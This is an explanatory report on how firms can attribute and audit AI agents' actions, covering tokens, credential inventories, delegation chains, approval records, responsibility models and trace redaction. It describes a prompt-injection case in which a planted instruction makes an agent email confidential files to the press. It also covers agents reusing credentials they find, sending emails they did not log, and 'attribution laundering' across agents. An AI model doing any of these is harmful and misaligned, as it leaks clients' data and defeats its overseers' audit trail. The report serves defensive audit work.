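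Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Anyone who can read a log containing complete bearer tokens can therefore use them until they expire. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who finds a token in a log file or crash dump and uses it to start a different transaction. They recommend logging token identifiers or hashes.

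A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a longer piece of text. The same token always gives the same fingerprint, but nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to a long random token. Hashes are particularly useful for two types of credential that have no readable identifier:

- **Opaque tokens**, which look like random characters to the service that receives them. The service has to ask the authorization server what they mean. It should record the answer at the time, since the server may later say only that the token is no longer active.
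- **API keys**, which are fixed strings that a program sends with each request.

Fingerprints of the same credential will match only if every system hashes exactly the same text in the same way. Short passwords need more care because an attacker can hash millions of guesses and compare the results. A firm that must fingerprint short passwords should use a keyed hash, which adds a secret to the calculation, and keep that secret away from the logs.

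Fingerprints also help when somebody finds a leaked key. An investigator can hash it and search the logs for every recorded use without copying the key into a search box or an incident report.

The search is more useful if the firm also has a credential inventory, a list of the credentials its agents can use. Each entry should include:

- The identifier or fingerprint
- The type of credential, and where the firm stores it
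- The person or team that owns it
- Every agent, script and person that can use it
- The systems it opens, and what it permits there
- The dates of issue, expiry, replacement and revocation

The firm should keep old entries in its list of credentials. Someone reviewing the March emails in April needs to know which credentials worked in March, and the current list may no longer contain them.

### What the standards drafts propose

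The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a model of agent identity called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It began as the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which reached its third revision in July 2026. An IETF working group then adopted that draft and replaced it with a new document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Zhao and colleagues cite its September 2026 version (00). AIMS is a work in progress, so a firm that claims to follow it should say which version it means.

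Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software that needs to identify itself to other software. The July draft has several requirements that bear on evidence:

- **One identifier per agent.** Each agent has exactly one workload identifier, which stays the same for as long as that identity exists. For the document agent, it could be `spiffe://example-firm.com/doc-agent`.
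- **A credential tied to the identifier.** The agent holds a cryptographic key and can prove it. The credential must have an expiry time and should be short-lived.
- **Separate names in the token.** When the agent acts for a user, `client_id` identifies the agent and `sub` identifies the user.
- **No credentials for the model.** The language model must not have access to the agent's credentials, because a malicious instruction in a file could otherwise persuade it to reveal them.

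The draft puts the agent's name in `client_id`, while McGuinness relies on the actor field. An investigator has to know which convention a firm followed before reading its logs, unless the firm records both fields.

A credential tied to a key gives better evidence of who used it than a bearer token does. If a log shows only that a bearer token was used, a thief could have used it. If the service also requires proof that the sender holds the agent's private key, a thief would have to steal or misuse that key too. One method in the draft also ties the proof to a particular request.

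Few public services seem ready for this. API Evangelist, which catalogues programming interfaces, scanned its collection in August 2026 and found only thirteen providers that declared support for mutual TLS, a common way for both sides of a connection to prove that they hold a key. The scan covered published descriptions, so it may have missed services that support mutual TLS without declaring it. It is also weak evidence about companies' internal systems, where the technique is probably more common.

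*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS to large platforms that may run many agents for each customer. It gives every agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns. If a platform reused a deleted agent's identifier, an investigator could blame the new agent for something the old one did.

### Where existing standards may fall short

IDPro's *Assembly Required* gives the AIMS authors' account of how their draft came about. In their view, "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." They argue that people proposing new identity systems for agents keep reinventing things that already work.

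South agrees to some extent. The OpenID Foundation paper finds that existing OAuth standards work well when an agent uses several tools inside one company. It also sets out four possible models of agent identity:

- **An enhanced service account**, with details such as the agent's model, provider and version
- **A delegated sub-identity**, which derives from the user's session but remains distinct from the user
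- **Federated trust**, so that organisations can recognise each other's agents without a central identity provider
- **A portable identity**, for which the agent holds its own keys and can prove who it is anywhere

An enhanced service account corresponds to an agent's own identity in the earlier table, and a delegated sub-identity corresponds to a delegated token. The other two models address how an outside organisation can check the agent's identity. This is harder because many workload identity systems depend on one organisation controlling the machines its software runs on.

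South also finds no popular protocol for an agent that serves a whole team. Suppose three employees with different permissions give instructions to an agent in a shared chat. A token's subject field can identify only one of them, so the mail log would list that employee even if another had asked for the email. The firm would need the chat history to correct the record.

The AIMS paper's claim that the necessary standards exist seems right for a company investigating its own agent on its own systems. South's objections matter more when the agent works across several organisations or takes instructions from several people.

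### What identity providers offer

Identity vendors began selling products for agents before the standards were ready. In October 2025, South listed Microsoft Entra Agent ID and Okta's agent identity product among services then in development or rolling out. These let administrators find, approve and audit agents much as they do human users. But the products worked poorly together because each vendor had its own approach. Employees of Okta, Ping Identity and Amazon Web Services co-wrote the July 2026 AIMS draft. Their involvement may help, but it doesn't show that those companies' products follow the draft.

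Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* shows what one provider can record. Auth0's Token Vault stores the tokens that an agent needs for outside services such as Google Drive and Salesforce. The user gives permission once, and the agent fetches a token from the vault whenever it needs one. Auth0's logs can then show:

- When the user connected the outside account, and which permissions the user gave
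- When an agent retrieved a token
- When the vault refreshed an expired token
- When the permissions changed

Auth0 suggests looking for repeated token refreshes at unusual hours, which may mean that an agent is stuck in a loop or that somebody has compromised it.

Even with the vault, the agent uses a token that belongs to the user, so Google's log may show only that the user opened a file. Auth0 concedes that the vault "does not fully solve the audit gap" and advises firms to give each agent run an identifier and send it with every request. An investigator can then match the vault's log to the outside service's log if that service records the identifier. Otherwise, the investigator may only be able to match entries by time.

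A buyer comparing these products should ask for a sample token and the log entries it produces, because a product can list every agent in a firm while other systems still record only the user's name.

### Long-lived keys

Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys an "antipattern for agent identity". Anyone with a copy of such a key can use it, and the key contains no information about who is using it. These keys also usually last a long time and are difficult to replace.

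A service's log can show that somebody used a particular key at 10:40, and a fingerprint can link that request to others made with the same key. But if the key has been valid for two years, there may be copies in old scripts, backups and the files of former employees. The inventory lists the people who should have had the key, but others may have had it too.

A firm that cannot get rid of fixed keys can still improve its evidence by giving each agent its own key. It should also replace the keys regularly, so that each key's fingerprint corresponds to one known period.

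Secure storage helps limit the copying of credentials. For Codex, OpenAI keeps login credentials in the operating system's protected store and requires employees to sign in through its own workspace. Signing in this way ties Codex use to a company account and makes the activity available in OpenAI's compliance logs. Neither measure changes what an outside service records when Codex uses a fixed key there.

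### Credentials that an agent finds

An agent that reads many files will sometimes come across a password or key, such as the SSH keys in the support-ticket example. If the agent then used one to log in to another computer, that computer would record an ordinary login by the credential's owner.

The authorization server cannot help here, because nobody asked it for a token. Its log would contain no grant to the agent and no sign of anything unusual. The investigator has to work from the other direction:

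1. Take the key's fingerprint from the login record.
2. Look up its owner and its normal uses in the inventory.
3. Search harness and endpoint records for an agent that opened a file containing the key before the login.
4. Check whether that agent then ran a command or opened a connection that matches the login.

If all four steps fit together, the evidence against the agent is strong. If the agent read the file but no record connects the agent to the login, somebody else may have used the key. An agent may also have printed the key in its output, where another person or program picked it up.

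Tools that remove secrets from traces can make step 3 impossible, because replacing a key with "[removed]" also removes the link to the login. Replacing the key with its fingerprint preserves that link.

An agent can also acquire new credentials legitimately. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) considers cases in which a permitted action returns a new resource or identity that the original permissions did not cover. For example, an agent with permission to create a test server may receive an administrator's password for it. The firm should add that password to its inventory as soon as the agent receives it. Otherwise, an investigator could trace everything the agent did with its original token and still miss what it did on the new server.

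### Tokens passed to sub-agents

Agents often hand part of a task to other agents. If the document agent asked a separate mail agent to send an email, the token could record both of them:

```json
"sub": "user:alvarez",
"act": {
  "sub": "agent:mail-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "agent:doc-agent" }
}
```

The outermost actor made the request, so here the mail agent contacted the gateway. The document agent, one level further in, acted before it. Jones and colleagues describe the inner entries as a history of the delegation and say that services must not use them when deciding whether to allow a request. Investigators can still use them, and if a gateway logged only the outermost actor, its records would omit the document agent's part in the email.

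*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* says that adding a level at every step gives a "complete, cryptographically bound delegation trail". That is true only if each agent exchanges its token before passing on the work. If the document agent gave its own token to the mail agent, the gateway would wrongly log the document agent as the sender. Kasselman and colleagues warn tools against forwarding tokens in a similar way because it makes theft easier. In some systems, an agent that exchanges the same token twice appears twice in the chain, so the number of levels may not equal the number of agents.

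A complete delegation chain does not show that each agent had only the access it needed. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that permissions should narrow at every step, but that the standard token does not enforce this. The mail agent might still have permission to read the whole matter folder. A token that allows an agent to read documents and send email also contains no rule against combining the two to send a confidential document outside the firm. An investigator should therefore record the scope at every step as well as the names.

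### Services that record only an account name

Some services receive a detailed token but write only "alvarez" in their logs. Others are too old to accept such tokens. South describes a common solution for these, in which a gateway checks the token and then sends the service a simple API key. This lets the agent use the service, but the service's log will contain only the key's account.

The gateway then has the only record that names both the user and the agent. It should log the token's identifier and a value that also appears in the service's log, such as a request number. Without a shared value, the investigator again has to match entries by time.

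Agents that operate a web browser cause a similar problem. They click on pages as a person would, and South warns that they bypass the controls that firms build around programming interfaces. To the website, their activity appears as part of the user's session. Giving the agent a separate account is probably the best remedy, since even a basic log would then be enough to identify it.

### From one token to every action

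Suppose the firm wants to know what else the document agent did around the time of its email on 4 March. An investigator with well-kept logs could proceed as follows:

1. Find the email in the mail gateway's log and note the token's identifier and issuer.
2. Look up the identifier in the authorization server's log to find the user, agent, client, scope, lifetime and grant, and any earlier token that the agent exchanged for this one.
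3. Find every other token that came from the same earlier token or grant, including refreshed tokens. Repeat this for each new token.
4. Search the logs of every service that accepts those tokens, and include requests that the service refused.
5. Match the results to the harness's trace to see the request and tool calls behind them.
6. List the services that do not log token identifiers, because finding nothing there proves nothing.

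The search might produce these records, which are invented to fit the example:

| Time | Log | Token | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:58:02 | Authorization server | `tok-4410` | Alvarez consents; agent receives its first token |
| 09:58:40 | Authorization server | `tok-52aa` | Agent exchanges `tok-4410` for a document store token |
| 09:58:41 to 10:01:07 | Document store | `tok-52aa` | Agent opens three files |
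| 10:02:12 | Authorization server | `tok-7c1e` | Agent exchanges `tok-4410` for a mail token |
| 10:02:15 | Mail gateway | `tok-7c1e` | Gateway delivers one email |

Starting from one email, the investigator has found three files that the agent opened first. Searching for `tok-7c1e` alone would have found only the email. If tokens last five minutes, an hour's work at a single service could involve a dozen of them, so step 3 is essential. That step works only if the authorization server records both the old and the new identifier at every exchange, which a firm should test before it needs the information.

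The same search shows which tokens may still work. Jones and colleagues say that an exchange doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one, so revoking `tok-4410` might leave the mail token valid until it expires.

Even a thorough search covers only actions that needed one of these tokens. The agent could have edited files on Alvarez's laptop without using a token. Since anyone who has a bearer token can use it, the investigator should also check that the requests came from the machine where the agent was running.

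### What a shared credential makes impossible

If the document agent had used a shared service account, the same search would return everything anybody had done with it. The investigator could still use the harness's trace to find emails the agent recorded sending, but could not safely attribute the rest.

In a case constructed by Zhao and colleagues, the mail gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without recording it, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the sender cannot be determined unless another record, such as a client identifier at the gateway, shows who sent the email.

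The investigator cannot clear the agent either. To show that it did not send the fourth email, the firm would need reliable records from everyone and everything else with access to the account, and one of those records would have to show the email being sent. The firm also cannot revoke only the document agent's access, because changing the password would lock out every other user of the account.

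Network addresses and working hours may narrow the list of suspects. If the fourth email came from a server that runs only the document agent, the agent probably sent it. If it came from a machine that also runs two scripts and an administrator's remote sessions, the firm may never find out who sent it. Giving the agent its own credential now would help with the next investigation, but the sender would still be missing from the March log.

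## Determining who was responsible

The firm has better evidence for the email to press@example.net than for the unexplained fourth email. The press email appears in the document agent's own log, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery of an attachment with the same fingerprint, so the firm can be fairly sure that the agent sent it. But a manager who asks who was responsible could mean any of several people.

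### The roles behind one email

"Responsible" can refer to whoever requested the task, approved the action, carried it out, configured or owns the agent, or answers for it to outsiders. The records that Zhao and colleagues constructed fill these roles unevenly:

| Role | Email of 6 March | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requested the task | Probably Alvarez | The agent's log lists `user:alvarez` as the user |
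| Approved the email | Someone using Alvarez's account confirmed it, but nobody approved it in the way P-7 requires | A confirmation in the chat interface, and no matching grant |
| Sent it | The document agent | The agent's log and the gateway's delivery record |
| Configured and owns the agent | Unknown | No record names anyone |
| Answers for it to outsiders | The firm, at least to begin with | The firm deployed the agent |

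The missing owner is a serious gap. The agent's configuration let it email any address, although its work involved only one outside lawyer. Whoever left the recipients unrestricted made this email possible, and a firm that keeps no history of configuration changes may be unable to identify that person.

Even the term "owner" can cover two jobs. Microsoft's identity system for agents, Entra Agent ID, separates owners, who usually handle technical administration, from sponsors, who answer for an agent's purpose and decide whether to keep it. Every agent identity needs at least one sponsor, and sponsors get no technical access. The document agent's owner might be the engineer who set its permissions, and its sponsor might be the head of the department that wanted it.

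### Carrying the user's identity through every step

User attribution means linking an agent's action to the person who requested or authorised it. It depends on two values that each system passes to the next along with the work. The **user identifier** shows whom the agent is acting for. Every system also includes a **correlation identifier**, such as `tx-23` for the March email, with its entry for the action, so one search finds all the entries.

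For an email that follows P-7, this would work as follows:

1. Alvarez signs in and types a request. The harness takes the user identifier from the sign-in, and never from the text of the conversation.
2. The model proposes an email. The harness creates a correlation identifier and logs it with the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint.
3. Alvarez approves the email through the authorization server, which stores the correlation identifier with the grant.
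4. The agent sends the email with a token that names Alvarez, and passes the correlation identifier to the gateway.
5. The gateway logs both values. The harness logs the result under the same correlation identifier.

A correlation identifier proves nothing by itself, because any program that sees it can copy it into another entry. For the same reason, the user identifier should come from a signed token. It can be a pseudonym, as long as every system uses the same one for that user.

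The agent's log records no grant or correlation identifier for another email in the constructed case, `tx-31`, and the firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Zhao and colleagues classify the email's compliance as undecidable. Alvarez or a colleague may have approved it properly, so the firm would be wrong to report a violation.

The IETF's July 2026 draft of AIMS recommends that operators be able to reconstruct an agent's whole chain of execution across services. Common protocols give them little help with this. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) note in *HANSARD* that MCP has no built-in audit feature and that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, provides only a correlation identifier.

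### Datadog's audit trail

Datadog sells monitoring software that includes its own AI agents. According to the company's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization*, its audit trail can record both the agent that acted and the user who authorised it.

When one of these agents acts for a user, the agent's details go into the fields that normally describe the user (`@usr`), and the user's details move to separate fields (`@delegator`). An investigator who searches only for `@usr.id` will find what the person did directly and miss everything an agent did for that person. The full search is:

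`(@usr.id:<USER_ID> OR @delegator.id:<USER_ID>)`

The trail also records whether the agent acted in `interactive` mode, where a user was present and approved the action, or in `autonomous` mode, where the agent responded to a system trigger and there is no delegating user. None of the three agent fields in Datadog's audit event reference shows what the user saw before approving.

Coverage is uneven:

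| Activity | Does the trail identify the agent? |
|---|---|
| Bits SRE | Yes, for most actions |
| Bits Chat, full page | Yes, with the requesting user |
| Bits Chat, inline panel | Not yet |
| Bits Security Analyst | Yes, with no delegating user |
| Bits Agent Builder | Not yet |
| Third-party or customer-built agents | No |

A person could make the same request in two Bits Chat windows and leave different evidence each time. The last row of the table matters more for most firms. If the document agent used Datadog through an API key, its activity would look like any other use of that key. An investigator who finds no agent activity in the trail should check the table before concluding that no agent acted.

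### Where the chain breaks

A responsibility chain links a person, through agents and tools, to the final effect. For scheduled jobs, the chain often has no person at the start. If the document agent sent statements every night, its token might name only the agent. The firm should record who created the schedule, who last changed it, and which instructions were in force. These records would identify someone to ask, but they would not satisfy version 3 of P-7, which excludes permissions that an agent obtains for itself. A person could approve a batch in advance, since the policy allows a single grant to list several documents for one recipient.

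In a shared workspace, a correct user identifier may not show whose instruction the agent followed. Nian and colleagues cite research on agents that serve several people through a shared memory, where material from one person's work carried over into another's without any attacker. Suppose a colleague once told the document agent to copy the press on all statements, and the agent saved this as a general preference. When Alvarez next made a request, the agent could follow the colleague's instruction in an email sent in Alvarez's name. An investigator could discover this only if each memory entry has an author and a date.

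Sub-agents and third-party tools tend to leave gaps in the record of who delegated a task to whom. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A gives a task to agent B. Agent B uses a third-party skill (a packaged set of instructions or code that an agent can load), and the skill calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log shows agent B's call to the service, but not that agent A started the task or that agent B chose the skill while it was working. Even Aegis, the software that checks tool calls before they run, records only the agent that made each call and its session, not the full chain of delegation that led to the call.

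A firm can improve its own records of hand-offs between agents, but it has less control over a tool supplier, which may hold the only evidence of what happened inside the tool. The firm should at least log the version and source of every skill an agent loads, since the supplier may have changed the skill by the time anyone investigates.

When an agent's sponsor leaves the firm, Entra automatically reassigns the agent to the sponsor's manager, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that this transfer happens silently unless the firm has set up notifications. An investigator who looked up the document agent's sponsor in June might therefore find a manager who had never heard of the agent. The firm needs dated records of past sponsors and owners as well as the current list.

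### A click and a grant

The document agent's emails of 4 March and 6 March both have some evidence of approval, but the approvals differ in quality:

| | 4 March (`tx-19`) | 6 March (`tx-23`) |
|---|---|---|
| Who recorded the approval | The authorization server | The agent's own chat interface |
| Contents of the approval | Alvarez's account, the time, the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint | Alvarez's account and the time |
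| Can the gateway's record confirm it? | Yes, the recipient and fingerprint match | No, there is nothing to compare |

The agent's log of 6 March records the recipient and fingerprint of the email that the agent sent, but the confirmation includes neither. Alvarez may have seen the full address and opened the attachment, or may have clicked "OK" on a message that said only "Send email?". The agent could also have replaced the attachment after the click. With a grant bound to the fingerprint, a replacement would not match, and the gateway could refuse the email if the firm had set it to check.

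It also matters who wrote the record. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories. In both, the agent's log contains a confirmation that a person approved an email's recipient and attachment, but in one of them nobody did. Without an independent record of the approval, a reviewer sees the same evidence in both cases and cannot soundly conclude that a person approved the email.

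The IETF draft likewise says that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". It recommends turning them into approvals at the authorization server, for example through a notification on the user's phone. The draft acknowledges that its suggested protocol does not fit well when an agent needs confirmation partway through a task, so firms may have to design this part themselves. They may also have to add fields to their logs because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the minimum audit fields in the September draft include the action but not details such as the recipient.

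A bound grant shows that someone signed in as Alvarez approved a particular recipient and file. It doesn't show that this person read the file or was Alvarez, since someone else may have used Alvarez's unlocked laptop. Asking people to approve every email could also teach them to click without reading, which is a good reason to let them approve emails in batches.

If the authorization server's log is complete, the email of 6 March broke P-7, but Alvarez may still have wanted to send it.

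### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues define two measures of responsibility records. **Attribution completeness** is the share of actions whose whole chain an investigator can recover:

actions with a fully recovered chain ÷ all policy-relevant actions

**Chain depth** is the average number of links recovered per action. The count starts with whatever carried out the action and works back towards the person, stopping at the first gap:

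total links recovered ÷ all policy-relevant actions

Suppose the document agent reads two files, uses a third-party skill to look up an address, and asks a mail agent to send an email:

| Action | Full chain | Recovered links |
|---|---|---|
| Read first file | Document agent, Alvarez | 2 of 2 |
| Read second file | Document agent, Alvarez | 2 of 2 |
| Look up address | Skill, document agent, Alvarez | 1 of 3 |
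| Send email | Mail agent, document agent, Alvarez | 1 of 3 |

- Attribution completeness: 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5
- Chain depth: (2 + 2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.5

The email scores only one link even if the gateway logged both the mail agent and Alvarez, because the document agent between them is missing from the record. This is strict but sensible, since without a record of the document agent, nobody can show how Alvarez's request became an email.

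Chain depth is easy to misread without the average length of the full chains. The full chains here average 2.5 links, so a depth of 1.5 is a poor result. A system whose full chains have five links could score 3 without recovering any chain completely. A firm that reports chain depth should also report the average full length, which it can measure with scripted tests.

### Recovering authorship from the text

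Sometimes the logs are gone and only the finished text survives, for example when somebody has pasted an agent's work into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called implicit execution tracing to find out which agent wrote each part of the text.

One method for identifying which agent wrote each part of a text gives every agent a secret key. A language model chooses each token according to a set of scores, and the software uses the agent's key to shift those scores slightly in a pattern unique to that agent. An auditor who holds all the keys can later test short stretches of the text against each one. Where the best match changes from one key to another, the auditor marks a boundary and assigns the text on each side to the agent whose key fits it best.

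The researchers tested the method on conversations among four to six agents, and it assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the correct agent. When they asked two language models to identify which agent wrote what from the text alone, neither exceeded 33%. Older watermarking methods reached up to 84.2% once the researchers gave each agent its own key. The new method beat the best alternative by 2 to 7 percentage points in each setting, so most of the benefit seems to come from giving agents separate keys.

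Another experiment tested whether existing techniques could use records of failed tasks to identify the agent that had caused each failure. With all agent identifiers removed, the techniques succeeded in 0% to 4.17% of cases. When implicit execution tracing restored the identifiers first, they succeeded in 21.51% to 24.45%. They succeeded in only about 33% to 54% of cases when the identifiers were intact, so much of the difficulty is unrelated to missing identifiers.

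These results would justify asking more questions about an agent, but not blaming it. The method also depends on several conditions:

- Every agent must cooperate and add its signal as it writes.
- A trusted auditor must hold a registry of the keys.
- Nobody has rewritten the text heavily, which weakens the signal.
- Nobody has forged another agent's signal, a threat that the researchers did not study.

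A firm that rents its model from a provider would probably need the provider to add the signal. Even then, the method could help show whether the document agent or the mail agent wrote a paragraph, but not who asked for the email or approved it.

### When several agents cause one effect

Tracing responsibility along a chain assumes that each party passed work to the next, but sometimes several agents contribute to an effect that would have happened even if any one of them had been removed. Sardianos and colleagues use the term "attribution laundering" for deliberately spreading a harmful act across interchangeable agents so that each can appear unnecessary. They propose a design, HANSARD, for investigating such cases.

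Investigators can test whether an agent caused the harm by replaying the recorded task with that agent suppressed and checking whether the harm still occurs. Suppose a mail agent sent a confidential statement, and a backup agent would have sent it if the mail agent had failed. If investigators suppress only the mail agent, the backup sends the statement instead. They therefore run another replay in which they suppress the mail agent and also keep the backup inactive, as it was in the original run. Neither agent sends the statement in this replay, so the mail agent counts as a cause.

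HANSARD then divides responsibility among the agents with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the difference each member makes across every order in which a group could form. It also calculates a "synergy residual":

(effect of removing all agents together − sum of the effects of removing each alone) ÷ effect of removing all agents together

The effect is 1 if removal prevents the harm and 0 if it doesn't. The table below compares the backup case with a simple sequence, in which the statement can go out only after the document agent passes it to the mail agent.

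| | Mail agent with a backup | Document agent, then mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one agent alone | 0 for each | 1 for each |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley share | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Synergy residual | (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1 | (1 − 2) ÷ 1 = −1 |

The Shapley shares are the same for these very different cases, but the residual distinguishes them. A residual near 1 means that the combination of agents caused the harm and no single agent was decisive.

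The design assigns accountability in a separate step, moving from agents to the people and organisations they acted for and giving more weight to those who could have foreseen and prevented the harm. Sardianos and colleagues also limit what investigators may claim. An account pieced together from a trace supports only a hypothesis. A claim about cause needs a protected, complete record and replays, and naming a person or organisation also needs independent witnesses in separately controlled systems. The firm's own logs might not meet that standard for the March email, though a manager deciding whether to change the agent's permissions could reasonably accept weaker evidence.

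Sardianos and colleagues have proposed HANSARD but have not built or calibrated it. Replays may be impossible if a provider changes its model without notice, and running them many times costs money. Backup agents that a firm installs for reliability can look like attribution laundering. A failure to find a cause does not clear anyone, because investigators can test only a limited number of combinations. Investigators also should not treat the numbers as shares of blame. Sardianos and colleagues cite a study in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgments.

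### Should the user answer for everything?

A simple rule would hold whoever gives an agent a task responsible for everything the agent does while carrying it out. Delegated tokens already identify that person. Users know the purpose of their requests, and they have a reason to check the results if they expect to be held responsible for them. The rule also gives the right result when a user requests the harmful act itself. If Alvarez had told the agent to send a confidential statement to a journalist, few people would blame the software.

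Injected instructions are a problem for this rule. Suppose Alvarez asked only for a summary of the matter folder, and a file from outside the firm contained a hidden instruction to email statements to press@example.net. The token would still name Alvarez, who didn't write the instruction and may not have seen it. Whoever planted it deserves most of the blame, but the firm may never find them. Of the parties the firm can identify, the agent's operator had the most control, because the operator allowed an agent that reads outsiders' files to email anyone. The developer also shares some responsibility. Sardianos and colleagues cite evidence that labelling content as untrusted does not stop it from influencing agents. But since that weakness is well known, the operator should have planned for it.

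Responsibility is harder to assign when a request is vague. Alvarez might have written "make sure everyone has the statement", and the agent might have taken "everyone" to include the press. Alvarez's wording would have been careless, but the operator could have made the agent ask what Alvarez meant, or required a grant that displayed the recipient. If Alvarez had approved a grant that clearly showed the address, it would be fair to hold Alvarez more responsible. Clicking on a prompt that showed only "Send email?" would be a much weaker reason to do so.

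Developers can argue that they cannot prevent all of these mistakes. Nian and colleagues point out that the text a model receives often omits the limits of a user's permission, so training the model to refuse harmful requests will not reliably keep it within those limits. This supports holding the operator responsible, since the operator sets the permissions. But an operator cannot inspect or retrain a model that it rents. If an update caused the same mistake at many firms, the developer could better explain and correct it. OpenAI's guide places responsibility on whoever deployed the agent, which is a sensible starting point for daily operations but also favors developers such as OpenAI.

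It seems fairer to assign responsibility according to what each party could foresee and control, as HANSARD does. Users would be responsible for what they asked for and knowingly approved. Operators would be responsible for permissions, approval steps and supervision, and developers for faults that an operator could not reasonably have found or guarded against. When an agent does something nobody requested, the operator will usually bear the most responsibility.

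Good records make this possible by showing what Alvarez typed, which files the agent opened, who set its permissions and what anyone approved. They cannot show whether Alvarez read the address before clicking, or wanted the press to have the statement. Someone will have to ask Alvarez, then check the answer against the records.

Zhao and colleagues say that a finding under P-7 does not decide legal liability. The European Union had proposed a directive that would have let courts presume causation in cases of harm from AI unless the defendant disproved it. The European Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, according to Sardianos and colleagues. Someone harmed by the email might therefore have to prove what caused the harm, largely from records that the firm and its suppliers hold.

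## Redacting traces without losing the evidence

The records that could show what happened on 6 March also contain much that the firm would not want outsiders to see. A full trace of the email includes Alvarez's request, the text of every file the document agent opened, the attachment, and any passwords in those files. Before the firm had an agent, the matter folder, the mailbox and the password store each had their own access rules. The trace copies material from all three into one place, so anyone who can read the trace can read part of the folder.

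A trace also contains information about the employee. Timestamps show when Alvarez was working, requests show what Alvarez needed help with, and approvals may show how long Alvarez looked at each message before clicking. Firms therefore often work from a redacted trace, in which they have removed or replaced personal data, secrets or confidential content. But redaction can also remove details an investigator needs.

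### The Warp exposure

Warp makes a software development environment in which programmers direct AI agents. In October 2026 an attacker reached some of its users' agent logs through a supplier. Bot Mutiny's *Warp Breach Exposes AI Agent Logs, Telemetry* (2026) quotes Zach Lloyd, Warp's chief executive, describing an "active and narrow-banded exploitation of a vendor in Warp's infrastructure". Antipov's *Взлом подрядчика — и журналы ИИ-агентов Warp под угрозой* (2026) gives more detail on what the company had and had not explained by 28 October.

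| | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An attack on a vendor | The vendor's name and the vulnerable component |
| Data | Agent traces and telemetry (data on how people use the product) | Whether these included source code, prompts or credentials |
| Scale | Roughly 1% of users | An exact number |
| Timing | Warp learned of the attack on 23 October and detected it "within hours" | A detailed timeline |
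| Method | A sophisticated technique, apparently involving a group of AI agents | Technical evidence, and what access the attackers gained |

Warp says on its website that it has at least 800,000 users, so 1% would be about 8,000 people. Warp notified the users it had identified, hired the security firm CrowdStrike and informed the police.

For those users, the most important missing detail is what Warp's traces contained. If the traces held credentials, users should replace every key their agents had touched, but they have much less to do if the traces held only times and tool names. The coding platform OpenCode had lost stored API keys shortly before, and Antipov reports that some of its users complained of unauthorised charges of up to $1,700.

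Warp's documentation gives some idea of what the traces could have contained. Warp stores transcripts, prompt attachments and uploaded files from some agent runs so that customers can inspect them later. Business customers can keep each type of data in their own storage, but any type they don't configure stays with Warp, even if the agents run on the customer's machines. Turning off telemetry does not delete these records. In an earlier version of the documentation, Warp promised that it redacts secrets in all AI interactions. That may have kept many keys out of the traces, but a filter for secrets would not normally remove source code or a client's name.

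### What a few missed credentials can do

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, published a fuller account of a similar incident in *An update on our recent security incident* on 13 November 2026. Cursor says an attacker obtained an access key it had issued to a supplier, Fireworks, and used the key to copy coding agent traces from storage the two companies shared. The traces were mostly from 2025, and Cursor had permission to use them for training models.

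Fewer than 0.05% of users had traces in that storage, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. But those few unredacted credentials let the attacker into some of Cursor's business software, which held archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials. On 29 October the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to publish a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

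A redaction tool that removes 99.9% of secrets may still leave an attacker the only one they need. Cursor had to tell affected customers which keys to replace, so it needed a way to identify the keys in the traces. If a tool had replaced each key with a fingerprint, the owner could have used the fingerprint to find the right key in an inventory, without the trace containing the key itself.

### What each method leaves in the trace

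The table shows how six methods would treat the address `press@example.net`. The labels are invented.

| Method | What goes in | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Not recording content | The address | Nothing, or only its length (17 characters) |
| Pattern-based masking | The address | `[REDACTED:email-address]` |
| Consistent pseudonym | The address and a private lookup table | `contact-12`, wherever the address appears |
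| Keyed hash | The address and a secret key | `addr-51c7`, wherever the address appears |
| Encryption | The address and an encryption key | Unreadable text that a keyholder can turn back into the address |
| Separate views | The whole trace and the reader's role | The full original, of which each reader sees a part |

Leaving content out of the log is the safest choice if thieves copy it, and Codex and Claude Code leave prompts out by default. But nobody can recover that content from the log if it is needed later. Leaving it out can also make the data seem safer than it is, because a logged file path may contain a client's name, and the session file on the employee's laptop may still hold everything that the central log left out.

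### What pattern-based masking misses

Pattern-based masking searches text for strings that look like secrets or personal data and replaces them with a label. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction* describes this method in AI Observability, a service for recording what AI applications do. A component in the customer's application checks each record before sending it to Grafana. For example, if an agent's command contains a GitHub access token in a web request, the stored command has `[REDACTED:bearer-token]` in place of the token. The component recognises database connection strings and the keys of many services, including Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Stripe.

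The documentation is unusually open about the gaps:

- Masking is off until a developer turns it on.
- Even then, it leaves users' messages alone unless the developer changes another setting. A password that Alvarez pasted into a request would therefore go into the log.
- The component does not look for names, postal addresses, phone numbers or government identity numbers.
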